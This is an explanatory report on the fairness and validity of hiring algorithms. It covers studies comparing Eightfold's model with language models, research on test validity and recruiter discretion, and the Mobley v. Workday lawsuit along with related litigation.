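Nobody applies for every kind of job, so the researchers also ran a more realistic version. They linked each applicant to the models that had screened other people who applied for at least one of the same jobs, reasoning that such applicants may share interests. This raised the average number of models per applicant from 1.23 to 145. They then drew models at random from each applicant's set.

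An applicant needed 25 draws to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. In reality, 84% of applicants had applied to only one position that pymetrics screened. A recommendation only meant that a human recruiter would consider them.

### Eightfold's model and the language models

The pymetrics data cover games, which are very different from resumes. For resume screening, the best comparison on real applications comes from Anzenberg and colleagues, who tested Eightfold's Match Score against nine general-purpose language models. They all worked at Eightfold.

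Every model received the same redacted resumes. The language models also received a prompt listing criteria such as relevant experience, skills and seniority, with instructions not to judge candidates on race, gender or other protected attributes. Eightfold had not trained the language models on any hiring data. The table shows each model's accuracy (AUC) and its lowest impact ratio for any group, with the model's median score as the pass mark.

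| Model | AUC | Lowest ratio by sex | Lowest ratio by race | Lowest ratio by race and sex combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.873 | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.77 | 0.919 | 0.684 | 0.624 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 0.851 | 0.773 | 0.616 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |

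Match Score had the highest accuracy and the smallest racial gaps. All nine language models fell below 0.8 for at least one combination of race and sex, and only DeepSeek R1 stayed above 0.8 for race alone. GPT-4o treated men and women almost identically but had a large racial gap, so a good result on one attribute does not guarantee a good result on another. Newer models may behave differently.

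The models with the lowest ratios favored Asian candidates. GPT-4o selected 76.6% of Asian candidates, 68.5% of white candidates, 65.9% of Black candidates and 59.3% of Native American candidates. Its ratio of 0.774 is the Native American rate divided by the Asian rate. GPT-4o selected Black candidates 96% as often as white ones. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick selected 66.2% of Asian candidates but only 46.7% of Hispanic ones.

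Anzenberg and colleagues attribute the gaps to bias inherent in the language models. They may be right, but the candidates had applied for different jobs, and the paper does not report how often each group succeeded. If Asian candidates more often applied for jobs that matched their resumes, even an unbiased model would select more of them.

Eightfold combined candidates from many industries and roles, so Match Score's ratios have the same weakness as pymetrics' pooled figures. At pymetrics, 82 positions had adverse impact even though the pooled ratio was 0.90. Match Score's ratio of 0.957 is better, but there could still be serious gaps at individual employers, and a sample of 10,000 spread over many jobs would be too small to detect most of them.

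The experiment does not test two of the paper's broader claims. The first is that employers need not trade accuracy for fairness. Match Score beats the language models on both, but to measure a trade-off, Eightfold would have to compare it with a version built without its safeguards against bias. The second is that outcomes are fairest when a model never considers race or sex. No model in the experiment received either attribute, so the results cannot show what difference withholding them makes.

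### Tests with invented applicants

Other recent tests of hiring software have used made-up resumes, which can show how a product behaves but not how it affected real applicants. *Humanless Resources?*, a July 2026 report by the campaign group Privacy International on two AI recruitment platforms, found that the same algorithm gave identical resumes different scores on different attempts. Generic resumes written by AI also scored higher than human-written ones, even though the AI-written ones left out obvious information. It is unclear whether either platform was trained on past hires.

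The problem at pymetrics was the opposite, because a score stayed with an applicant for most of a year. An inconsistent scorer does give rejected applicants a real second chance, but only because their first score was partly random.

A model can also look fair because it barely distinguishes between candidates. Webster tested eight widely used AI platforms on fictitious resumes and found that several that seemed relatively unbiased could not tell relevant experience from irrelevant experience. Webster tested general-purpose AI, but the same explanation could apply to the 690 pymetrics positions that showed no adverse impact against Black applicants after correction.

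## Do the scores predict good work, and do they beat recruiters?

Some hiring scores predict how people will perform, and in the few field studies that compare them with recruiters or managers, the scores do better. Most of that evidence concerns questionnaires, or resume models that employers and researchers built for themselves. Nearly all the published figures on vendors' games and video interviews come from the vendors themselves.

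### Measuring validity

Psychologists usually measure criterion validity as the correlation between people's scores and a later measure of their work, most often a supervisor's rating. A correlation of 0 means the scores don't predict performance at all, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

Real correlations between scores and job performance are far below 1. Suppose an employer hires the top-scoring half of its applicants, and scores and performance both follow bell curves. If the correlation is 0, half of the people it hires will be better workers than the average applicant. That share rises to 60% with a correlation of 0.3 and to 67% with a correlation of 0.5. An employer that hires thousands of people benefits from this improvement, but the scores will still be wrong about many individuals.

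Supervisors' ratings are unreliable, so even a perfect measure of ability would not match them closely. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation between scores and ratings upward. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.60, an observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.25 / √0.60 = 0.32.

### Testing only the people who got the job

An employer can measure performance only for the people it hired. If it hired them for their high scores, those scores will all be similar, and the correlation between scores and performance shrinks. Psychologists call this range restriction.

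Suppose a score correlates at 0.50 with performance among all applicants, and the employer hires the top 20%. The standard deviation of the scores among the people hired is only 0.47 times what it was among applicants, and the correlation falls to 0.26. An analyst who knows this ratio, u, can work backwards from the correlation r among employees:

corrected r = (r / u) / √(1 − r² + r² / u²) = (0.26 / 0.47) / √(1 − 0.26² + 0.26² / 0.47²) ≈ 0.50

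The distortion also occurs when the employer considers more than the score. Suppose nine applicants have every combination of 1, 2 or 3 points on a test and 1, 2 or 3 points in an interview, and performance is the sum of the two. Each extra test point is then worth one point of performance. If the employer hires only the three applicants with a total of 5 or more, the one with 2 test points performs at 5 and the two with 3 test points average 5.5. Among those hired, an extra test point seems to be worth only half a point, because the person with the lower test score had to get the top interview score to be hired.

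The correction can overstate the correlation. Researchers in a predictive study test applicants and later see how those hired perform, while in a concurrent study they test current employees. The employer usually hired those employees by some other method, so their scores still vary widely. If the true correlation in a concurrent study is 0.26, the formula above would wrongly raise it to 0.50.

*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that psychologists had made this mistake for decades. About 80% of the studies behind the standard estimates were concurrent, but reviewers had applied corrections derived from predictive studies. The same researchers had recalculated the estimates in 2022, leaving out the correction wherever they saw no sound basis for it.

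### The revised estimates

The table compares the 1998 figures, which psychologists had cited thousands of times, with the 2022 revision. The fourth column converts each revised figure into the share of good hires, assuming the employer takes the top half, as in the example. The last column gives the gap between white and Black people's average scores in standard deviations, and positive values mean white people scored higher.

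| Method | Validity, 1998 | Validity, 2022 | Above-average workers among the top half | White–Black gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions for all) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% | 0.54 |
| Background questionnaire, scored from data | 0.35 | 0.38 | 62% | 0.33 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% | 0.67 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% | 0.79 |
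| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.21 | 57% | −0.07 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% | 0.32 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% | 0.49 |

The background questionnaire is the traditional hiring method most similar to a predictive hiring model. Its designers weight each answer by how well it predicted the performance of earlier employees. When experts choose the weights by judgment instead, the validity is only 0.22. Fitting a score to past outcomes is therefore a respectable method, at least with large samples and a sound label.

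These are averages, and individual studies vary a lot. The middle 80% of validities for structured interviews range from 0.18 to 0.66. The low end for the data-scored questionnaire is 0.26, so a cautious employer might prefer it even though its average is slightly lower. Sackett and colleagues also note that the best methods are all specific to the job, while tests of general traits do worse. That favors custom assessments, if the employer has enough data to build them, over pre-built tests of traits like grit.

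Cognitive ability fell furthest in importance. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) estimates its validity at 0.22 in data from this century. Since cognitive tests also show the largest racial gap, their lower validity makes them harder to justify. Sackett and colleagues calculated that a combination of six common methods has a validity of 0.61, and that giving the cognitive test no weight lowers this only to 0.56. With the old estimates, the same change cut validity from 0.66 to 0.46.

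Some psychologists reject the revision. They point out that the old studies of cognitive tests recorded the spread of employees' scores, which was often narrower than in the working population, so a correction was necessary. Sackett and colleagues accept that this narrowing, called range restriction, can matter in concurrent studies, which test current employees. But they calculate that it matters only if the new score correlates above 0.70 with the hiring method the employer originally used, and the employer hired no more than one applicant in ten.

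*A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates* (Steel and Fariborzi, 2024) gives some support to the lower figures. Steel and Fariborzi analyzed 649 validity estimates for cognitive tests from four periods and found that applicants for the same occupation have become more alike, which they attribute to rising education. The range of employees' scores is not especially narrow when compared with that of today's applicants rather than the whole population, and corrections for range restriction are now minimal in about 75% of cases.

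Predictive hiring models could be an exception, because the scores of a resume model trained to copy a company's past decisions may correlate very strongly with the judgments that got the company's current staff hired. The program at St George's, for example, matched the assessors 90% to 95% of the time. Testing such a model on current employees could seriously understate its validity, and the company could not tell by how much without outcomes for the people it had rejected.

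### Games, videos and resumes

Sackett and colleagues left games, video interviews and automated text scoring out of their revision because it covered only methods with existing meta-analyses. In 2023 they were still waiting for enough studies of the newer tools to make a comparison.

Pymetrics has kept its results on how its games relate to job performance confidential. HireVue reports that its cognitive games correlate at 0.51 to 0.67 with traditional cognitive tests, but those figures don't measure how well the games predict job performance. If a game correlates at 0.6 with a test that correlates at 0.22 with performance, and the game predicts performance only through what it shares with the test, then the game's correlation with performance is about 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.13.

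The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for video interviews. HireVue's models correlate at 0.69 with trained raters, and structured interviews have an average validity of 0.42, so the expected validity is about 0.29. The company's white paper reports 0.25 to 0.49, depending on the job outcome, which is plausible. HireVue staff also published the highest figure, the correlation of 0.556 between interview scores and teachers' later ratings. That model is one of the few published examples trained on a single employer's performance records, but nobody outside the company has repeated the test.

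Eightfold's evidence for its resume model concerns employers' decisions, so it does not show whether high scorers do better work. Outside researchers have stronger evidence on resume models, but they studied models that they or an employer had built. Whether a commercial product works as well depends on its label and data, which vendors seldom reveal.

### A score that works for one group only

Differential validity means that a score predicts performance better for one group than for another. It can go unnoticed when the overall correlation is respectable or when selection rates are equal. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 50 of each would do the job well, and the model passes 50 of each.

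| | Good workers passed | Weak workers passed | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0.60 |
| Women | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 0 |
| Everyone | 65 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.30 |

The impact ratio is 1.0, and the overall validity of 0.30 is about as good as that of a cognitive test. A vendor could advertise both numbers, but a woman who would do the job well has a 50% chance of rejection, compared with 20% for a man who would do it well.

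Differential validity can arise if a model learned from a workforce with few women, or if its features capture men's work histories better than women's. A vendor can detect it only by calculating the correlation between scores and performance separately for each group. If the true validity were 0.30 for one group and 0.15 for another, a vendor would need performance records for about 310 people from each group to have an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Vendors therefore cannot use this check on a custom model built on 50 current employees.

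*Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (Autor and Scarborough, 2004) cites several major reviews which suggest that common employment tests predict performance about equally well for minority and other workers, despite marked differences in average scores. Those are traditional tests, with fixed questions that psychologists designed and studied for years. A model that chooses among thousands of words or dozens of measures of how applicants play a game could easily predict better for one group than another.

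### What recruiters do without a model

A weak or biased score might still do better than the people it replaces. Li and colleagues review evidence that people screen applicants poorly. They cite a survey of research in many fields, which concluded that expert judgments are "virtually never better than a mechanical judgment rule". In a study of elite professional firms, recruiters favored applicants who shared their hobbies, and one said she loved anyone who played squash.

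Discrimination is part of this baseline. In a large experiment with fictitious resumes, Kline, Rose and Walters found discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of positions. Discrimination can begin before anyone weighs an applicant's merits. In an Eastern European study described by Li and colleagues, hiring managers paid less attention to resumes with Roma-sounding names.

None of this shows that a given model is better than recruiters, since a model can learn those recruiters' preferences. Finding out requires comparing the two directly at a real employer.

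### A personality test in 1,363 stores

Autor and Scarborough studied an American retail chain that replaced paper applications with computer kiosks between June 1999 and June 2000. At the kiosks, applicants took a 100-question personality test from the vendor Unicru. Store managers saw each score as green, yellow or red, but still interviewed applicants and decided whom to hire. Stores received the kiosks at different times, so the researchers could compare stores that had the test with those that did not yet have it. Their data covered 33,924 hires, of whom 8,363 had taken the test.

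Workers hired with the test stayed 10% to 12% longer. Black applicants scored 0.19 standard deviations below white applicants on average, and Hispanic applicants 0.12 below, but the racial mix of the people hired did not change. Tenure rose by similar amounts among minority and white workers.

Autor and Scarborough explain why a test with a racial gap in scores had no effect on the racial mix of hires. The effect depends on how the test's bias compares with that of the method it supplements. If managers' impressions already favor white applicants as much as the test does, managers learn nothing new from it about the groups' averages. It only helps them choose better within each group. Autor and Scarborough conclude that both methods were probably unbiased, meaning that the gaps reflected real differences in tenure.

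That conclusion relies on tenure as the measure of good work, but people also leave because of how managers and colleagues treat them. The result also does not show that the test would pass the four-fifths rule, since a test can have adverse impact without making a company's hiring less diverse than before. Scarborough worked for the vendor's parent company, although Autor chose the retailer and the data agreement did not restrict their conclusions.

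The test measured standard personality traits, and the researchers do not say it was fitted to the retailer's records. The study therefore provides evidence about scoring applicants by computer, but little about models that learn from an employer's past hires.

### Managers who overrule the score

Hoffman, Kahn and Li's *Discretion in Hiring* (2015) studied a test that was closer to a predictive hiring model. A vendor compared applicants' answers to an online questionnaire with their later job performance, rather than with recruiters' choices, and used the answers that predicted best to sort new applicants into green, yellow and red. It sold this test to 15 companies that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service work, such as data entry or call centers.

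The companies introduced the test at different times in different places, and the data included nearly 266,000 hires. Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, after weeks of paid training, so keeping people longer was valuable. Workers hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer.

Managers could overrule the test and often did. To measure how often, the researchers counted every pair in which a manager hired an applicant with a worse color rating over one with a better rating, then divided by the largest possible number of such pairs. Suppose ten green and ten yellow applicants compete for five jobs, and the manager hires three greens and two yellows. Each of the two yellows was hired over seven greens, which makes 14 pairs. Hiring five yellows would have made 50, so the exception rate is 14/50, or 28%. The average rate in the data was 22%.

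Managers who overruled the test more often made worse hires, the opposite of what we would expect if they were noticing something it missed. When a manager's exception rate (how often they overruled the test) was one standard deviation higher, their hires stayed about 6% less time, even compared with colleagues hired at the same location from similar applicants. The test also raised tenure less where exceptions were common, by about 9% at a location with an exception rate one standard deviation above average, compared with just over 25% at a location with an average rate.

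The data do not include job offers, so some yellow hires counted as managers' exceptions may have been made only because a green applicant turned the job down. The researchers found the same pattern where there were at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely. Among applicants whom managers first passed over and then hired in a later month, greens who had lost out to a red stayed 14% longer than the red, and yellows stayed 12% longer. Greens who had lost out to a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, but that estimate is imprecise.

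Managers might also have accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers. The researchers had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the hires and found no sign that exceptions improved it.

Some of the exceptions may still have been good decisions, and managers may choose better when hiring for other jobs. The work in this study was simple and solitary, and the managers generally did not supervise the people they hired. The study did not examine the race or sex of the people hired, so it cannot show whether the exceptions helped or hurt diversity.

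### A model trained on one company's own decisions

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports a field experiment with a model that a large company trained on several hundred thousand applications it had received over four years for software engineering jobs. The features came from the resume and included education, former employers, skills and how often each word appeared. The label was whether the applicant had received an offer, so everyone the company's screeners had rejected counted as a failure.

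The model then scored about 40,000 new applicants and flagged roughly 800 with at least a 10% predicted chance of an offer. A random half of these automatically got an interview, while the other half went to the screeners as usual. Neither the screeners nor the interviewers knew about the experiment.

The screeners chose to interview about 50% of the flagged applicants in their half. In the other half, where flagged applicants were invited automatically, about 80% were interviewed, and most of the rest had withdrawn. With 400 people in each half, that means about 120 extra interviews with applicants the screeners would have rejected. Of these applicants, 37% passed, which would be about 44 extra offers.

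Cowgill reports that applicants chosen only by the model were 14% more likely to pass the interview than those chosen by both the model and the screeners. They were also more likely to accept an offer and, once hired, were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by the code they contributed. These hires were more often women, members of racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges, or people without a referral or previous job. Much of their advantage was in what interviewers recorded as leadership and cultural fit, which many people would expect a human to judge better than a model.

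Cowgill also tested whether the screeners' opinions added anything to the model's predictions. Predictions that combined the two gave nearly all the weight to the model, and Cowgill found no type of applicant for whom the screeners did better. A simple formula that weighted a few variables well recovered 70% to 90% of the model's gain, although the company might not have found the right weights without building the complex model first.

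The paper is a draft. Some comparisons are still blank, and the rise in offer acceptance is given as 18% in one place and about 15% in another. The paper covers one job in one location. More importantly, the model only added interviews. The experiment shows that a model can find good people whom recruiters overlook, but employers more often use scores to reject applicants, and the experiment did not test that.

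### How inconsistent recruiters help the model

Cowgill argues that the model can avoid some of the screeners' mistakes, even though it learned from the company's own decisions, if the screeners were inconsistent. Applicants they would usually reject sometimes got an interview because of a screener's mood, the weather or which screener happened to open the file, and these accidents worked like a small experiment in interviewing such applicants.

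In the simplest version of the theory, a recruiter repeatedly chooses which of two types of applicant to interview. The better type passes the interview with probability p₁ and the other with a lower probability p₀. The recruiter is prejudiced against the better type and picks it in only a share q of cases. In the records, the better type gets offers at a rate of q × p₁ and the other at a rate of (1 − q) × p₀. The model always picks the type with the higher rate. The table uses assumed values of 0.6 for p₁ and 0.3 for p₀.

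| Recruiters pick the better type | Offer rate, better type | Offer rate, other type | Model always picks | Recruiters' choices who pass | Model's choices who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 0.24 | 0.18 | The better type | 42% | 60% |
| 20% of the time | 0.12 | 0.24 | The other type | 36% | 30% |

In the first row, the model chooses the better type despite the recruiters' prejudice. In the second, it turns their strong preference into an absolute rule and does worse than they did, because they occasionally chose the better type and it never does. The result changes at q = 1/3. If the better type had a larger advantage, the model would need fewer accidental hires of that type to favor it.

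The theory implies that consistent, expert recruiters may provide the worst training data, because they rarely try unusual candidates. A model that closely matches past decisions has probably learned from consistent recruiters, so a vendor that looks for a close match will tend to avoid the cases where a model could help most. If interviewers also underrate the better type of candidate, inconsistency in choosing whom to interview may not be enough for the model to prefer that type. In this example, it is never enough once interviewers fail to record half of that type's successes.

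The argument also holds only if the accidents are random. If recruiters made exceptions because of something real that the resume did not show, the model would overrate that type of applicant, as it does in bias reversal. Cowgill's results fit the theory because the largest gains came from applicants whom screeners rarely chose but judged inconsistently.

Cowgill suggests that recruiters may treat college grades inconsistently enough for a model to learn from the variation, but may treat race or sex too uniformly for that. This could be one reason why the supervised model that Li and colleagues trained on another company's interview results reduced the share of interviews going to Black and Hispanic applicants, even though it appeared to beat the recruiters. Once a company follows its model consistently, its decisions vary less, and the next model has less to learn from.

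Cowgill also warns against judging a model by its weights. Suppose a model deducts five points for having no experience, while recruiters in effect deducted ten. An auditor who read the code would find a penalty for beginners, yet more beginners would get interviews than before.

### When recruiters see the score

The field studies offer little evidence that a person will catch the model's errors, though most employers keep one in the process on that assumption. The managers in the study by Hoffman and colleagues often overruled the test and made worse hires as a result. When the company in Cowgill's study told its screeners what the model had decided, they deferred to it.

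Deferring to an algorithm is dangerous when its advice is biased. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen resumes for 16 occupations with help from simulated AI models, some of which preferred candidates of a particular race. Norton (2026) reports the result under the headline *Recruiters Follow AI’s Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. If people follow biased recommendations that often, most of the bias would reach the shortlist despite human review, and an employer with fair-minded recruiters could end up with less diverse hires than if it had given them no advice. Because the simulated models had learned nothing from any employer's records, the experiment shows how people respond to biased advice but doesn't measure how often real products give it.

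Even a fair shortlist may have less effect than the employer expects. *Hiring with Algorithmic Fairness Constraints* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2023) analyzes a process in which an algorithm draws up a shortlist under a fairness rule and an unbiased manager chooses from it. The rule's benefit can disappear at the manager's step. Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply, equally qualified on average, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. The algorithm shortlists the ten best of each sex, so the men on the list all score above 87.5, while the women's scores range from 50 to 100.

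If the manager looks for qualities unrelated to the score, about half of the five hires will be women. But a manager who looks for the same qualities that raise the score will hire the five highest scorers, typically four men and one woman, the same ratio as among the applicants.

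## Who must check these models, and who is liable?

No US federal law requires an employer or a vendor to test a hiring model before using it. The employer has to justify the model only after applicants have shown that it disadvantages a protected group, and applicants have usually sued the employer, not the vendor. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California, tests whether they can sue the vendor instead. New York City and several states have added their own duties, most of which concern notices, records or selection rates. Only the European Union's AI Act directly regulates the data and labels a model learns from, and the EU has postponed those duties.

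### Suing the vendor

In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, which sells software that employers use to collect and sort job applications. Mobley said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through it since 2017 and that every employer had turned him down. He alleged discrimination based on race, age and disability.

Federal discrimination law covers employers, employment agencies and employers' agents, and Workday argued that a software supplier is none of these. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024. In July 2024 she ruled on a revised complaint and rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, which is a business that finds workers for employers. But she accepted that it could be an agent, because its customers had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting applicants to its software. She also dismissed the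 claims of intentional discrimination, which left only disparate impact.

The agent theory is older than hiring software. Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024) lists precedents for the ruling, including a 1982 case about a pension company that ran retirement plans for universities.

Lin's reasoning depends on who chooses the criteria. If an employer sorts applicants by age in a spreadsheet and refuses to interview the older ones, the company that makes the spreadsheet software is not liable. Workday's software was allegedly "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. A vendor whose model sets the criteria is therefore more exposed to liability than one whose software applies a filter the client wrote.

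Responsibility for a custom model is harder to assign because both the client and the vendor shape its criteria. The client chooses the top performers, and the vendor fits the model to them. In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California deferred the question of how much of any disparity came from employers' preferences and how much came from Workday's algorithms.

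### What the applicants allege about training

The complaint alleges that the algorithms are "only trained on incumbent employees at a company", which lets a feature called the Workday Assessment Connector build a uniform workforce with the help of pymetrics. It also alleges that this feature can detect when a client disfavors members of a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. If these claims are true, the software would inherit past bias the way a model trained on biased decisions does.

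Nobody has proved either claim. Workday told the court that the connector is only a bridge to other companies' AI, but offered no evidence for this at the time. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, describes the plaintiffs' broader allegation that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces. Workday disputes this too. It told Fortune (2025) that its AI only compares the qualifications in an application with those the employer has asked for.

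One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, seems to work roughly like that. It extracts skills from the job posting and the resume, then rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Such a tool may not learn from past hires. It could still have a disparate impact, for example if older applicants describe the same skills in different words. Correcting an employer's old records would not fix that.

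Workday also says its tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. That is a weak defense against a disparate impact claim, because a model can rely on proxies without identifying anyone's race. The plaintiffs point out that Mobley's resume names Morehouse College, a historically Black college.

### How much do 100 rejections prove?

Lin found the claim plausible because of the number of rejections, their timing and the allegations about biased training data. Some rejections arrived outside business hours, and at least one came within an hour of the application. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she concluded that these facts supported an inference that the software was rejecting Mobley for "a factor other than his qualifications, such as a protected trait".

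The number of rejections is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem. The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who testified that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application independently had that chance of success, only about one person in 2,700 would fail 100 times in a row. But a person with a 2% chance each time would have a 13% chance of failing all 100 times, whether or not the software was biased.

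The timing suggests that a computer sent the rejections, but it could have been applying a fixed rule rather than a predictive model. For example, an employer that requires a license can automatically reject everyone who answers "no" to a question about it, even at two in the morning. To show disparate impact, the plaintiffs need data on how the software scored many applicants from different groups.

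### The collective of older applicants

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act allows people with similar claims to sue together as a collective, which each person has to join individually. On May 16, 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective of people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and had been "denied employment recommendations". An applicant belongs to it if:

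1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
2. The result was not a recommendation to hire.
3. The employer received that result, or Workday's software rejected the applicant automatically.

The definition left open whether a score of "good" counts as a recommendation. The definition does not require applicants to have been qualified for the job, because at this stage the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Qualifications could matter later, if individuals seek damages.

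Preliminary approval requires only plausible allegations, and its only effect is to notify potential members that they can join. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period, so the notice could go to hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that "[a]llegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice".

Workday also argued that the effect of the Assessment Connector would depend on the makeup of each employer's existing staff, so there was no single policy to challenge. Custom models can behave this way. Lin held that such differences do not defeat the case if the plaintiffs can use statistics to prove a net effect across employers. Her approach helps applicants when most of the gaps run in the same direction, but serious gaps at individual employers may not show up in a net figure, as happened at pymetrics.

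In July 2025 Lin extended the collective to applicants assessed with HiredScore's features, even though Workday had bought HiredScore only the year before. More than 15,000 people have since joined the collective.

### The rulings of 2026

In March 2026 Lin ruled that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination law. HR Dive reported that Workday had pointed out that two federal appeals courts had held the opposite. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Heather Bussing dismisses Workday's arguments as mostly weak, but the two appeals court rulings make this argument a serious risk for the plaintiffs. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately. The age claim could still fail on a later appeal if a higher court decides that applicants can't bring such claims, whatever the software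 did.

A second dispute concerned a plaintiff with asthma who has survived cancer. Lin dismissed her disability claim in March because the complaint did not explain how the software could have discriminated against her. The revised complaint said that hiring tools can pick up signs of illness such as medical leave or interruptions in employment, and in June Lin let the claim proceed. A model that marks down any gap in a work history will mark down many people who took time off for treatment, even with no information about why they were away. It can therefore disadvantage them without detecting cancer or asthma, which Bussing had doubted a screening tool could do.

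The June ruling also widened vendors' possible liability under California law. Workday had argued that the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act did not protect applicants who live elsewhere. Lin disagreed, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she also held that an agent is directly liable under that law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. If higher courts agree, a vendor based in California could face claims from applicants across the country.

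Lin also sided with Workday in throwing out a new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same tools in its own hiring. Both went beyond the changes she had allowed the plaintiffs to make.

Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports a ruling from around the start of June that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the company does not have to hand them over. This may be Workday's most useful victory. Three weeks after the ruling, Workday told HR Dive that it "rigorously" tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. That may well be true, but the plaintiffs cannot check the claim against the company's own results and have to build their own analysis from applicants' records.

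### Workday's motion to break up the case

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the lawsuit as a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request on November 10 and moved to decertify the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes both filings.

Workday's main argument is that the case involves several separate systems rather than one. The plaintiffs challenge three features: Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits an opening; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. According to Workday, two companies built these features and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to turn them on. More than 11,500 organizations use its software. Workday says that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so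 a court would have to examine separately for each job whether Workday acted as the employer's agent.

Workday also says there is "no evidence" that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the collective. This could be decisive, because anyone the AI did not score falls outside the definition.

Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data obtained for the lawsuit do not record it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. A disparate impact claim needs both a measured disparity and proof that the challenged practice caused it. In 2025 Lin suggested estimating age from graduation dates. That would be better than nothing, but wrong estimates would shrink the measured disparity, and some older applicants leave dates off their resumes.

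Workday also argues, much less convincingly, that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not. People joined this lawsuit because employers had rejected them, so they would describe rejections in either case. A useful test would be whether, among all applicants, the gap in outcomes between older and younger people is wider at employers that use the features.

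Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue, but only individually, and few people can afford to sue a software company over a job they might not have got anyway. These questions are all procedural, and no court has yet decided whether any Workday tool discriminated against anyone.

### Three other complaints

The applicants in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, don't need to prove discrimination. They are suing under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which is best known for regulating credit reports but also covers reports that a company compiles about people for employers to use in hiring. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims*, they allege that Eightfold compiled such reports and used them to rank applicants, drawing on unverified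 information from third parties without applicants' knowledge or consent.

If the plaintiffs win, applicants could see the information Eightfold holds about them and dispute mistakes in it. This would help someone whose profile lists the wrong job, but it wouldn't reveal whether the model had learned a recruiter's prejudice, which could make a score unfair even if all the applicant's data were correct.

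In *Harper v. Sirius XM Radio*, filed in Michigan in August 2025, a job applicant sued the employer. Arshon Harper, who is Black and says he applied for about 150 of the company's jobs, alleges that its screening software relied on past hiring data and on proxies for race such as schools and zip codes. Suing the employer avoids the dispute over whether a vendor counts as the employer's agent, since discrimination law clearly covers employers. But the employer may know very little about how the vendor trained the model.

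In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups filed a complaint about Intuit, a financial software company, on behalf of a deaf Indigenous employee. She had sought a promotion and had to take a video interview on HireVue's platform. According to the complaint, Intuit refused her request for human captioning and later rejected her, advising her to practice "active listening". HireVue replied that Intuit had not used its AI scoring in that interview. If so, no trained model was involved, and the complaint is mainly about accommodating a disability.

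### Federal enforcement since April 2025

The EEOC supported Mobley in 2024, when Workday tried to have the case dismissed. The agency has since reversed its position on disparate impact, the legal theory underlying the case. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to avoid using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement as far as possible. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the guidance on algorithms the EEOC had cited in Mobley's favor has also been deleted.

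An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so courts must still apply the law when applicants sue. The main loss is EEOC investigations, in which the agency can demand an employer's records before anyone goes to court. A rejected applicant usually does not know which model scored them, or even that one did. Private plaintiffs must persuade a judge that their claim is plausible, which took Mobley 17 months, before they can ask for such records.

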